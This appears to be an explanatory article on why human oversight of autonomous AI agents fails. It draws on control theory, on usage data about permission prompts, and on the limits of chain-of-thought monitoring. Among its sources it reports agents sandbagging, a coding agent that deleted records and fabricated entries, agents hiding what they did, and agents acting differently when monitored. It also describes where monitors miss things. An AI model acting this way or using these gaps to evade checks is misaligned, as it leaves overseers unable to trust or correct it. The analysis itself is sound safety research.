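# Why human control over autonomous AI agents often fails in practice

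## What it means to oversee an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, over many steps, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can run programs, edit files, search the web, send messages or hand part of its work to other agents without a person typing each instruction. Oversight means watching an agent and stepping in before, during or after its actions when it errs. The overseer may be the programmer who started the agent, an operations team at the company that uses it, or staff at the company that built it.

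### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. By itself, the model can only produce text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore treats an agent as a combination of four things: the model, the "harness", the environment where the agent's actions take effect, and the person or institution that delegates the task. The harness is the software that feeds text to the model, carries out the actions it requests and handles its passwords and permissions, so whether a model is dangerous can depend on its harness.

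Suppose a programmer looks after a shop's billing software, and an automatic test shows that invoices dated 29 February come out wrong. She tells an agent, in one sentence, to find out why the test fails and fix the program. The model writes a short plan (read the test, find the code that handles dates, correct it, run the test again). Then it requests its first tool call, a single action for other software, called the harness, to carry out. In this case, the harness opens the test file and adds the contents to the text the model is working from. The model uses that result to request the next step, a search for the date function. It goes on to request an edit and a test run, reads the resulting error message, and requests another edit. When the test passes, the model writes a summary and the cycle ends.

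Nothing in this cycle guarantees that the plan matches what the programmer meant, or that the actions match the plan. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society, calls the potential for these mismatches the goal-plan-execution gap. The agent might correct the way the program handles leap years, or it might patch only the date in the test and leave next leap year's invoices wrong. Its summary could read much the same either way.

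### Before, during and after the work

Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They divide oversight into steering before the agent starts, monitoring while it runs, and auditing after it finishes.

Steering covers both permissions and instructions. The programmer can confine the agent to one folder, cut off its internet access, cap its spending or require approval for certain actions. She can also explain the billing rules and review the plan before work begins. A withheld permission protects her even when nobody is watching. But limits set in advance only cover dangers that somebody foresaw, and an agent permitted to edit the billing code can still edit it badly. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses a car's fuel injector as an example of a device that engineers can safely leave to fixed limits,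 because they can specify the situations it will meet. The paper argues that nobody can design such limits completely for a system whose context changes or whose range of action is open.

Short instructions leave the agent to guess at the method, but exhaustive ones take so much work to write that the task is no longer worth delegating. The biologists argued over this trade-off. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions, but the detailed version cost more to run.

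While an agent works, a person can approve its actions one at a time or watch it and interrupt. A permission prompt lets someone refuse an action before it runs, including a harmful one that no rule anticipated. How much they catch depends on whether the action looks wrong by itself. A command to delete the customer database does, but a harmful edit to one line of a date function may not. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of AI-written code changes in complex systems is not meaningful, since even the developers of such software often do not know what a change will do. That seems too sweeping for the database command, which a person can refuse without understanding the code, but it fits the date function edit well.

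A person watching an agent can also miss errors. On a task about walking fruit flies, the laboratory's lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right leg positions. If the two lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check was quick and sensible, but the plot would still look plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, which can easily happen when data move between a programming language that starts counting at zero and another that starts at one.

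An auditor can find errors in an agent's method because they have the finished record and don't have to keep up with a running agent. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. Its answer fell within the permitted margin. The team discovered only by reviewing the agent's steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

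Audits are laborious. Passi and Singh cite a run of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, so anyone checking how they reached the answer had to read 7,230 words. Audits also happen after the damage is done. Manheim and Homewood point to bank fraud as a case where late detection can be good enough, because the bank can sometimes reverse the payment. If nobody can reverse an action, an audit can only help prevent similar damage in the future.

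*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 expert seminar, defines two common terms for the human role while a system works. With a "human in the loop", a person approves the system's output. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and can intervene. A programmer who answers a prompt before every edit is in the loop, while one who lets the agent run and watches the screen is on the loop. If the programmer goes to lunch, the agent has to wait in the first case but keeps working in the second.

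Having a person in the loop does not by itself guarantee much control. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person only to tick a box in an essentially automated process. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This suggests that people push back more readily on a plan than on a single action, though the low figure does not prove carelessness, since most single actions are harmless.

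As users gain experience, they also move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work, from the agent's start to its stop). Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. It may be, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

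### Oversight as a feedback loop

Overseeing an AI agent works as a feedback loop, in which a controller observes a system, compares it with a goal and acts to correct it. A thermostat does this by measuring a room's temperature, comparing it with the setting and switching the heating on or off. In oversight, the goal is what the responsible people want to happen and what they want to prevent. The sensor is whatever carries information about the agent to the overseer, such as logs, alerts or the text of the model's reasoning. The overseer judges whether the agent is still acting in line with the goal. The actuator is whatever puts that decision into effect, such as a denied permission, a revoked credential or a shutdown. The agent then stops or continues under the new conditions, and the sensor picks up the result.

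In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a nearly identical account, in which an "oversight layer" monitors a "task layer" and intervenes in it. They also argue that effective oversight often needs several oversight layers working at different speeds. In the billing example, the programmer might stop a bad edit within seconds. Her team might notice over some weeks that the agent keeps mishandling dates, and change its instructions. A compliance officer might read customers' complaints and require a different set-up altogether. The slower layers act too late to stop the first wrong invoice, but they can prevent many later ones.

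An AI agent can complete a cycle with every tool call, sometimes in seconds, and it does not wait for its overseer unless someone has made it wait. The overseer's loop is complete only when a person has looked at what the agent is doing, understood it and acted. Doing one of these steps well does not make up for missing another. Complete logs don't help if nobody reads them, and, as Passi and Singh remark, a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, gives exact conditions for when a loop like this can work.

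### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish "control" from "oversight", terms that many writers use interchangeably. In their scheme, control takes place before or during operation and acts directly on the system to prevent failures, through measures such as programmed limits, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or a shutdown procedure. Oversight either consists of management and policy or comes after the fact, as with audits, incident reports and reviews. It often aims to detect and repair failures, or to give people reasons to avoid them in future. Manheim and Homewood call the two together "supervision".

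Oversight can prevent harm only through control. An alarm for unusual behaviour prevents nothing unless whoever hears it can stop the system. A company that lists its logs, quarterly audit and review board may have described only oversight in this narrow sense, without any means of control.

Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the line between oversight and control is not always sharp. A factory line with a human quality inspector could be an automated process under a person's oversight, or a single system in which the person is part of the control. They also allow for "active oversight", in which someone monitors the system in real time and triggers a control when needed. Passi and Singh, like Gaube and colleagues, use "oversight" to cover both monitoring and intervening. In that wider sense, control is the part of oversight that acts on the system.

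### Nominal and effective oversight

A company can appoint someone to watch its AI agents, write that duty into a policy and provide a stop button, yet the agents may cause as much harm as before. Nominal oversight exists in a policy, role or interface, whether or not it affects outcomes. Effective oversight detects harmful actions and changes the outcome in time. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to "effectively" oversee high-risk systems.

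*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions an overseer must meet to reduce risk.

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not give it, and neither does a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".
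- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would bring about. It need not be complete.
- Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. A severely sleep-deprived person lacks it. So does someone whose job is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
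- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. Malice is the obvious way to fail here, but a conflict of roles will do, as when a recruiter has to find the strongest candidates and also guard against unfairness in the selection.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions, though each is a matter of degree and the context determines how much is enough. The conditions map onto the loop fairly well. Epistemic access depends on the sensor, causal power depends on the actuator, and self-control and intentions belong to the judgement in between. Sterz and colleagues don't make time a separate condition, but treat time pressure as something that reduces epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power. Passi and Singh, who write specifically about agents, make timely intervention one of their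 four components, alongside knowledge, observation and control. Treating it as a separate component seems better for a system that may take its next action within seconds.

Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. An overseer whose stop button does not work is therefore neither effective nor to blame for what she could not stop, though her employer may well blame her anyway. Passi and Singh use the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in that position, who absorb the responsibility for failures that others shaped. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to carry more of that responsibility.

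Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe. This test can give a different result from checking the four conditions. A capable, well-informed and willing overseer can still miss an error, and harms can fall because the agent improved while its overseer was not paying attention. The four conditions help to explain why an arrangement fails, but establishing that it fails requires counting the harms people caught and missed.

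### How long agents now work alone

Researchers use hours to measure both how long an agent runs unattended and how difficult a task it can finish, but these are different things. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's latest evidence. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It also reports that the models still fall short of people where the work calls for judgement.

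Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that such figures describe real work. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than projections from METR's chart imply. Zhu and Cai caution against reading the measure as the number of hours an agent can safely go unwatched. It gives the hours a person would need for the task, and its best-known form counts a task length as within an agent's reach at 50% success.

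Most unattended stretches are short. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. People were also less involved in harder work. Across the software that other companies build on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, according to a classification by Anthropic's own model.

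Since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans start by default in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and quotes an engineer at the self-driving firm Nuro whose agent ran from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the overnight run is surely not typical.

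The number of agents per person has grown too. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports OpenAI's figures on its own research staff. By mid-October, more than two thirds of them ran at least four agents at once. Daily agent work per researcher had risen from four hours to more than 45, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays, for one person to keep track of. The agents succeeded on their own in 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March.

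## What control theory says a working feedback loop needs

*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI that acts in the physical world, says that one of control theory's central concerns is the conditions under which a feedback loop stays "stable, accurate, and safe". Some of the theory's results set limits on the oversight of AI agents that diligence cannot overcome, but others depend on equations that nobody has for an agent.

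### Observability and controllability

A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from the measurements alone. It is controllable if the available actions can move it from any state to any other. The engineer Rudolf Kalman defined both ideas mathematically.

Suppose the agent repairing the shop's billing software has also begun to corrupt customer records. Let e stand for the number of failing tests and h for the number of corrupted records. The programmer's dashboard shows only e. From one step to the next, the two numbers change like this:

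e(next) = 0.5 e + c h

h(next) = 1.2 h

At each step, the agent fixes half of the failing tests, and the number of corrupted records grows by a fifth because the agent copies bad data from one record to another. Each corrupted record causes c new test failures.

If c is zero, the corruption never affects the sensor's reading. With eight tests failing at the start, the dashboard shows 8, 4, 2, 1 whether the agent has corrupted ten records or none. After 20 steps, the ten corrupted records have grown to about 380, and every test passes. Paying closer attention would not help the programmer, because she sees the same numbers in both cases.

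If c is 0.1, she can work out h without measuring it. Suppose the dashboard shows 8 failures and then 5. Four of those five are left over from the previous step, so corrupted records must have caused the other one, and at 0.1 failures each, there must have been ten of them. She needs to know both the 0.5 and the 0.1 to calculate this. In any linear system (one where each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones) with n variables and no noise, if n successive readings don't determine every variable, further readings won't help.

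Controllability can fail even when the system is observable. Suppose a second dashboard displays all of the corruption, h, but the programmer can only send the agent back to the tests. Her action changes e but not h, so the corruption keeps growing. A command that restores records from a backup would act on h.

A hidden variable matters much less if it shrinks by itself. If a nightly job repaired corrupted records faster than the agent produced them, the programmer could mostly ignore the corruption. Kostina and Hassibi (2016) point out in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* that only the parts of a system that grow when left alone need substantial feedback.

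Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, restate both conditions for companies that run AI agents. Observability requires the company's tests and logs to cover the parts of the agent's state that can drift. Controllability requires that the available interventions, such as revoking a tool or terminating the agent, can return the agent to safe operation from any state it can reach. Many ordinary set-ups would fail this second condition, for example if an agent could delete a database that has no backup, since no intervention could reverse the deletion.

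### How much delay a loop can bear

An overseer who sees everything can still act too late. Telukunta and colleagues imagine a company where one agent sorts IT support tickets and mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password. The agent writes this conclusion to a shared store, where other agents read it and start locking accounts, which produces more tickets. At least at first, such an error grows at a rate proportional to its size.

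The simplest model has an error x that grows at rate a, and an overseer who removes it in proportion to a reading that is τ minutes old:

dx/dt = a x(t) − k x(t − τ)

Here k is how strongly she reacts. Without a delay, any k larger than a brings the error down to zero. With a delay, she keeps correcting for an error that has already shrunk, overshoots, and then reacts late to the overshoot too. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) proves that no k can make this loop stable once aτ reaches 1.

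If an error doubles every 10 minutes, its growth rate a is ln 2 / 10, or about 0.069 per minute, so the delay must stay below about 14 minutes. An unchecked error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in that time.

In practice the limit is tighter. For a given k, the longest delay the loop can tolerate is arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²). This approaches 1/a only when k is barely larger than a, which means the overseer removes errors barely faster than they appear. Reacting more strongly to old information lowers the limit, which falls to about 8.7 minutes if she reacts twice as strongly as the error grows (k = 2a).

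All this applies to an overseer who responds only to the size of the old reading. One who also considers how fast the error is changing can tolerate up to roughly twice the delay. One who estimates the current error from the old reading and a record of her corrections since then can tolerate even more. *Rapid stabilizability of infinite-dimensional control systems with time delays* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of linear systems, this kind of history-based feedback makes a delayed system as easy to stabilise as the same system without the delay.

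However, the model has to be accurate. Suppose readings reach the overseer 30 minutes late, and she believes that errors double every 10 minutes. She sees an error of size 1, estimates that it has since grown to 8, and removes 8. She then waits to see the result before acting again. If errors really double every 8 minutes, the true size was about 13.5, so about 5.5 remains. After the next round, about 30 remains. Her corrections shrink the error only if the true doubling time is between about 9.5 and 10.7 minutes. With a delay of 5 minutes, the same method works for any true doubling time above about 4 minutes.

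Process engineers routinely deal with long delays. A note from the industrial automation company Valmet, *How to control processes with large dead times*, describes a chart that compares the real process with the one the controller was tuned for. One axis shows the real delay divided by the assumed delay, and the other shows the same ratio for how strongly the process responds. If either ratio gets too high, the loop becomes unstable. The engineer has to trade speed of response against tolerance for errors in the assumptions about the process. An overseer of AI agents who relies on prediction faces the same tradeoff, and she also has to forecast what the agent will do next and how it will respond to her last correction.

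### How much information the overseer must receive

Feedback can also arrive promptly but carry too little information. By the data-rate theorem, if an error grows by a factor λ at each step, a controller needs more than log₂ λ bits of feedback per step to keep the error bounded. The answer to a yes/no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose the overseer knows only that the error lies within some range, which grows by a factor of λ at each step. A message that picks one of M options can at best narrow the error to one of M equal parts of that range, so her uncertainty shrinks only if M is larger than λ. Choosing among M options takes log₂ M bits, so she needs more than log₂ λ bits per step.

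Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, prove that a controller stabilizing a single variable under random disturbances needs a choice of ⌊λ⌋ + 1 messages at each step, and that this many is enough. Here λ is the factor by which the error grows at each step without control, and ⌊λ⌋ is λ rounded down. An error that less than doubles at each step therefore needs only one yes/no answer per step. Kostina and colleagues credit Nair and Evans with showing that if message length can vary, an average of log₂ λ bits per step is enough.

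A bounded error can still be large. Kostina and Hassibi calculate how much more information it takes to keep errors small, and find that the requirement rises without limit as the target approaches the best achievable performance. In one of their examples, performance is far worse below about 1.4 bits per step, improves a lot between 1.4 and about 4.3 bits, and barely improves beyond that.

The classical theorem assumes that a perfect sensor sends its readings through a narrow channel. An overseer of agents more often has plenty of bandwidth but a poor sensor. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* that the same threshold applies in this case, regardless of how noisy or distorted the readings are. No overseer, however clever, can make up for a sensor below the threshold. Meeting the threshold is not always enough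 either. If the readings fit two very different possibilities, the overseer may lack only a little information and still be badly wrong about the size of the error.

Now take permission prompts. Users of Claude Code approve about 97% of the single actions it asks to take, by Anthropic's count. An answer that is "yes" 97% of the time carries at most

−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03 ≈ 0.19 bits.

Comparing this figure with the threshold requires the right measure of information. Ordinary mutual information measures how strongly two variables are related, regardless of which influences the other. In a feedback loop, the overseer's earlier answers partly determine the agent's behaviour, so the two would be correlated even if she had stopped looking. Kostina and Hassibi, like Li and colleagues, therefore use directed information, which is the sum over steps of I(xₜ; yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is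 the system's state and y the reading. Each term measures what a new reading reveals about the state beyond what earlier readings revealed. An answer cannot reveal more than its own unpredictability, so 0.19 bits remains the upper limit.

At 0.19 bits per step, an overseer who relies on these answers alone cannot contain an error that grows by more than about 14% per step, or one that doubles within five approvals. If the error doubles every 10 minutes, she would need to answer a prompt at least every two minutes, even with perfect judgement. If 3% of the actions are harmful and she refuses 3%, but only half of her refusals hit a harmful action, her answers carry about 0.05 bits each, enough to contain growth of about 4% per step. If she refuses actions at random, her answers carry no information about which ones are harmful.

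The answer to a permission prompt carries little information because almost anyone could guess it in advance. In Kostina and colleagues' scheme, the controller usually receives the sign of the error, which it cannot guess, so a single yes/no answer is much more informative. Plan reviews also provide more information per answer than permission prompts. The same users reject 39% of plans, so each answer can carry up to 0.96 bits, though one plan may cover dozens of actions. A written correction can carry far more than either.

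### Requisite variety

The data-rate theorem concerns what the overseer learns, and a related limit from cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines, animals and organisations) concerns what she can do. Under W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, published in 1956, a regulator can hold something steady only if its responses are varied enough to match the disturbances it faces.

The simplest form of the law follows from counting. Suppose there are 12 kinds of fault, the overseer has three responses, and the same response to two different faults always leads to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one fault. If only one outcome is acceptable, she can reach it for at most three of the 12 faults.

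*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to AI and distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will actually do in operation. A heater powerful enough for a blizzard has the intrinsic variety to cope with one, but its effective variety falls short if somebody has configured it never to run at full power. By the same reasoning, a company that can revoke an agent's credentials but whose staff would never dare to do it has less effective variety than its policy suggests. Timing also matters, because a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will fail however strong the heater is.

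Telukunta and colleagues go much further, arguing that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially" because the number of things agents can do multiplies with every added agent and tool, while a person's capacity is fixed. Ashby's law does not show this. The counting argument assumes that the same response to different faults gives different outcomes, which isn't true of a stop button. Stopping an agent in time has much the same result whether it was about to delete a file or email a customer. An overseer who is content with a stopped agent can therefore manage with very few responses. If she also wants the work finished, she needs a suitable correction for each kind of mistake, so the law does limit what she can control.

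They express their condition as an inequality in which human variety, multiplied by the gain from tools such as automated sorting and summaries, must at least equal the agents' peak variety. This is a sensible prompt for planning, but testing it requires someone to decide first which behaviours count as different. For example, a million harmless file edits that all deserve a "yes" call for one response.

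They give another version in terms of information, H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), which cannot serve as a test because it is always true. H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, H(A) is the unpredictability of the agents' behaviour, and H(A|O) is how much of that unpredictability remains once the overseer's behaviour is known. The right-hand side is the information the two have in common, which can never exceed H(O), so even an overseer who decides by flipping a coin satisfies the inequality.

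### The "good regulator" theorem

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem stating that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Chin and colleagues take this to mean that a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it is trying to influence, and argue that the model should also cover the later effects of the decision-maker's actions. Telukunta and colleagues infer that human supervisors should work from structured descriptions of how their agents behave rather than from raw logs.

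Both recommendations are reasonable, but it is disputable whether the theorem supports them, because the proof uses "model" in a very weak sense. The regulator responds to the state of the system, and the response and the state together determine the outcome. A good regulator is one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible. If it responded to the same state in different ways, and these led to different outcomes, it would add avoidable unpredictability. So the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response for each state, and this table of responses is what "model" means in the proof.

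A rule such as "refuse if the tests fail, approve if they pass" would count as a model under the theorem if it were the best rule available. So would a lock that always stays shut, if staying shut were always best, even though the lock contains no model of burglars in the ordinary sense. The proof does not establish that a regulator has to predict or understand anything. Defenders of the theorem can fairly reply that a mapping from states to responses is a model in a recognised mathematical sense, and that the best regulator's behaviour does have to fit the system, but neither point shows that supervisors need a mental picture of their agents.

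The delay example supports that point better. An overseer whose readings are half an hour old has to estimate what is happening now, and whether her corrections help depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Control theory applied to AI agents

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) study an AI agent that is itself the controller of a physical system, such as a vehicle. The agent may adjust its settings, switch between strategies, call outside tools, rearrange its own workflow or revise its goals. They show that all of these reduce the same stability margin. The rate at which the system would settle under a fixed controller has to exceed the sum of separate terms for the speed of adaptation, the speed of redesign, the total delay, and the frequency of switching and rearranging. A slow tool call therefore leaves less margin for changing strategy.

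In one simulation, Eslami and Yu's formula required an average of at least 1.30 seconds between changes of strategy, and the simulated system became unstable at about 1.2 seconds. Adding delay raised the limit. The formula and the simulation agree well for a system of two variables with known equations. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still be stable. They also acknowledge that the quantities in it may be hard to bound for large language models. A person overseeing an agent is in a different position from an agent steering a car, but the idea of a shared margin probably still applies to her, because time spent on one stage of review is not available for another.

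*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) proposes a stage that evaluates a model's intended actions before they are executed. The paper argues that agents violate the assumptions of classical control theory because their reasoning is partly random and their state partly hidden. These seem the wrong reasons to worry, since the theorem of Kostina and colleagues allows for random disturbances at every step, and the concept of observability exists because engineers often cannot see the whole state.

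Telukunta and colleagues also reviewed public records of 62 AI agent failures. They traced 84% of them primarily to a single agent's own loop, but in 82% of the cases another layer, such as human supervision or day-to-day operations, had also failed. This is some evidence that failures seldom stay in one loop, though it is weakened by a classification rule that favoured the earliest layer involved. The review also did not test any of their equations.

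### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

A few of these results don't require equations describing the agent, so they apply to AI agents as theorems. If two situations produce identical readings, an overseer who has only those readings cannot respond to them differently. A yes/no answer that is "yes" 97% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information. Ashby's counting argument applies wherever its assumption about outcomes holds, and the good regulator theorem also applies in its thin sense.

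The 14-minute limit and the log₂ λ threshold are only guides, because both require a growth rate and there are no agreed state equations from which to calculate one. Telukunta and colleagues write the agent's next state as a function of its current state, its action and outside disturbances. They define the state as the agent's plan, context and tool results, but do not specify that function. When an error spreads in a countable way, like the locked accounts, a company could measure how fast the number rises and roughly estimate how much delay it can tolerate. When an agent has misunderstood its instructions, it is unclear what to count.

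Mathematicians have extended the data-rate results beyond linear systems. *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, by Nair, Evans and colleagues, covers smooth systems without randomness whose state is fully visible. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) covers general systems over a limited period. These extensions are of limited help because they still require a specified rule for how the system moves. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) emphasises that, even with such a rule, keeping a nonlinear system near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems. For linear systems, similar methods solve all three.

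A feedback loop has stricter requirements when the system's equations are uncertain. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (Okano and Ishii, 2014) derives limits on how little information a controller can receive and how wrong its estimates of the system's parameters can be, but nobody knows how wrong such estimates are for AI agents.

Another difficulty is that harm from an agent is often a single event, while stability is a long-run property, and a stable system can still make large excursions. In the scheme of Kostina and colleagues, when an unusually large disturbance knocks the system out of its expected range, the controller enters an emergency mode. It applies no correction while it searches ever wider ranges for the error, and starts to bring the error back only after finding it. The theorem still holds because the long-run average stays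 bounded. An overseer could not handle the deletion of a customer database this way, because she has to step in before the command runs, regardless of any growth rate. The theory fits best where small errors build up and somebody can still undo them, as with wrong invoices.

Finally, an agent may respond to being watched, whereas a room does not change its temperature because a thermostat is measuring it. Li and colleagues assume a fixed relation between the state of the system and the reading. If an agent behaves differently when it detects a monitor, that relation depends on the monitoring, and readings taken during a test may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves outside it. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta's 2026 safety policy lists awareness of monitors among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

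A second source of information that does not pass through the agent gives some protection. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which uses the hazard-analysis method STPA, describes an intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chats and flags bomb threats. One danger it considers is deception through the sensor. The human controllers check samples of what the agent did and did not flag, and also compare its flags with threats they hear about from other sources. An agent that had learned to look good in the samples still could not influence a tip-off from somebody else.

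## What overseers can see of an agent's reasoning and actions

### What reaches an overseer

When the agent has finished working on the shop's billing software, the programmer has four incomplete sources of information about what it did: the log of its tool calls, its chain of thought (the text in which the model worked through the problem before acting), the summary it wrote at the end, and the corrected program.

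An agent's log shows which files it opened, which commands it ran and what came back, but not its reasons for doing so. Automated monitors are software, often other AI models, that review what an agent does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, highly destructive actions are often incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing any reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to recognise from actions alone. For example, an agent that fails a test may lack the ability or may be underperforming on purpose, and its actions can look the same either way.

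A chain of thought might give an agent's reason for an action, but it leaves out what happened outside the reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor had to judge whether the model had the user's consent before it acted. A monitor that read only the reasoning sometimes got this wrong because it could not see a later message in which the user had given approval.

Overseers often do not get the raw reasoning text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank what a monitor may see by its distance from the model's computation. The model's internal activity is closest, followed by the raw reasoning text, the provider's summarised or filtered version, and finally the explanation in the user interface. They argue that a provider's summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor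 needs to judge the model's confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Specialists can lack the raw text too. When the outside evaluator Apollo counted how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated, it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

The agent's summary is the easiest record to read, but it comes from the model the programmer is trying to check. Passi and Singh call an agent's narration of its own motives a poor substitute for a reliable audit. They say the same of chains of thought, which they describe as after-the-fact explanations. That description fits a closing summary better than it fits text that a model writes before it acts and then works from.

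The final output can be right by luck, as with the single fly that stood in for the whole group. It can also look complete when it isn't. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells the case of an investor who spent days building a software prototype with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and fabricated thousands of fake entries. Someone who only checked that the database was full would have missed both problems. Some of what agents report cannot be trusted. The technology site The Decoder reported in 2026 that the 44 incidents of deliberate misbehaviour METR documented include fabricated results and attempts by agents to hide what they had done.

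### Why a chain of thought may not show the reason

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, producing each through a large internal calculation. Its chain of thought is produced this way too, and is not a record of the calculation. The model reads the chain of thought as it writes, so that text can influence what comes next. But a fact in the prompt can also influence the answer through the internal calculation without appearing in the chain of thought.

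Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a monitor can use it to work out what they want to know about the model's behaviour. A chain of thought can have either property without the other.

The early tests of faithfulness, from 2023 onwards, used hints. Researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is A". When the remark changed the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues report in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) that it rarely did in these tests. They repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and again found that the hint influenced answers more often than the reasoning mentioned it.

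Li, Ma and colleagues looked for faithfulness in a model's internal activity. They had DeepSeek-14B analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on this activity while the model reread its own reasoning. The probes detected quite accurately whether the reasoning contained a given step, such as identifying a flaw. However, a classifier given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model was reading.

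In a second experiment, the researchers tested cause and effect by holding the pattern of activity that went with identifying a flaw at its average value while the model worked. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while doing the same to random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the stated step affects the answer, but the difference is small and, for the verdicts, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

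### Reasoning that a task cannot do without

Scott Emmons and colleagues gave a good reply to the hint experiments in 2025. They argued that the models could have answered without any chain of thought, so the text could have been a justification written afterwards. Someone can multiply 7 by 8 in their head and give any account of how they did it, but to multiply two six-digit numbers they will probably need to write out the working, which others can then read. On this view, overseers can rely on reasoning text for exactly the tasks that are too hard to do without it, which should include the more elaborate kinds of harm.

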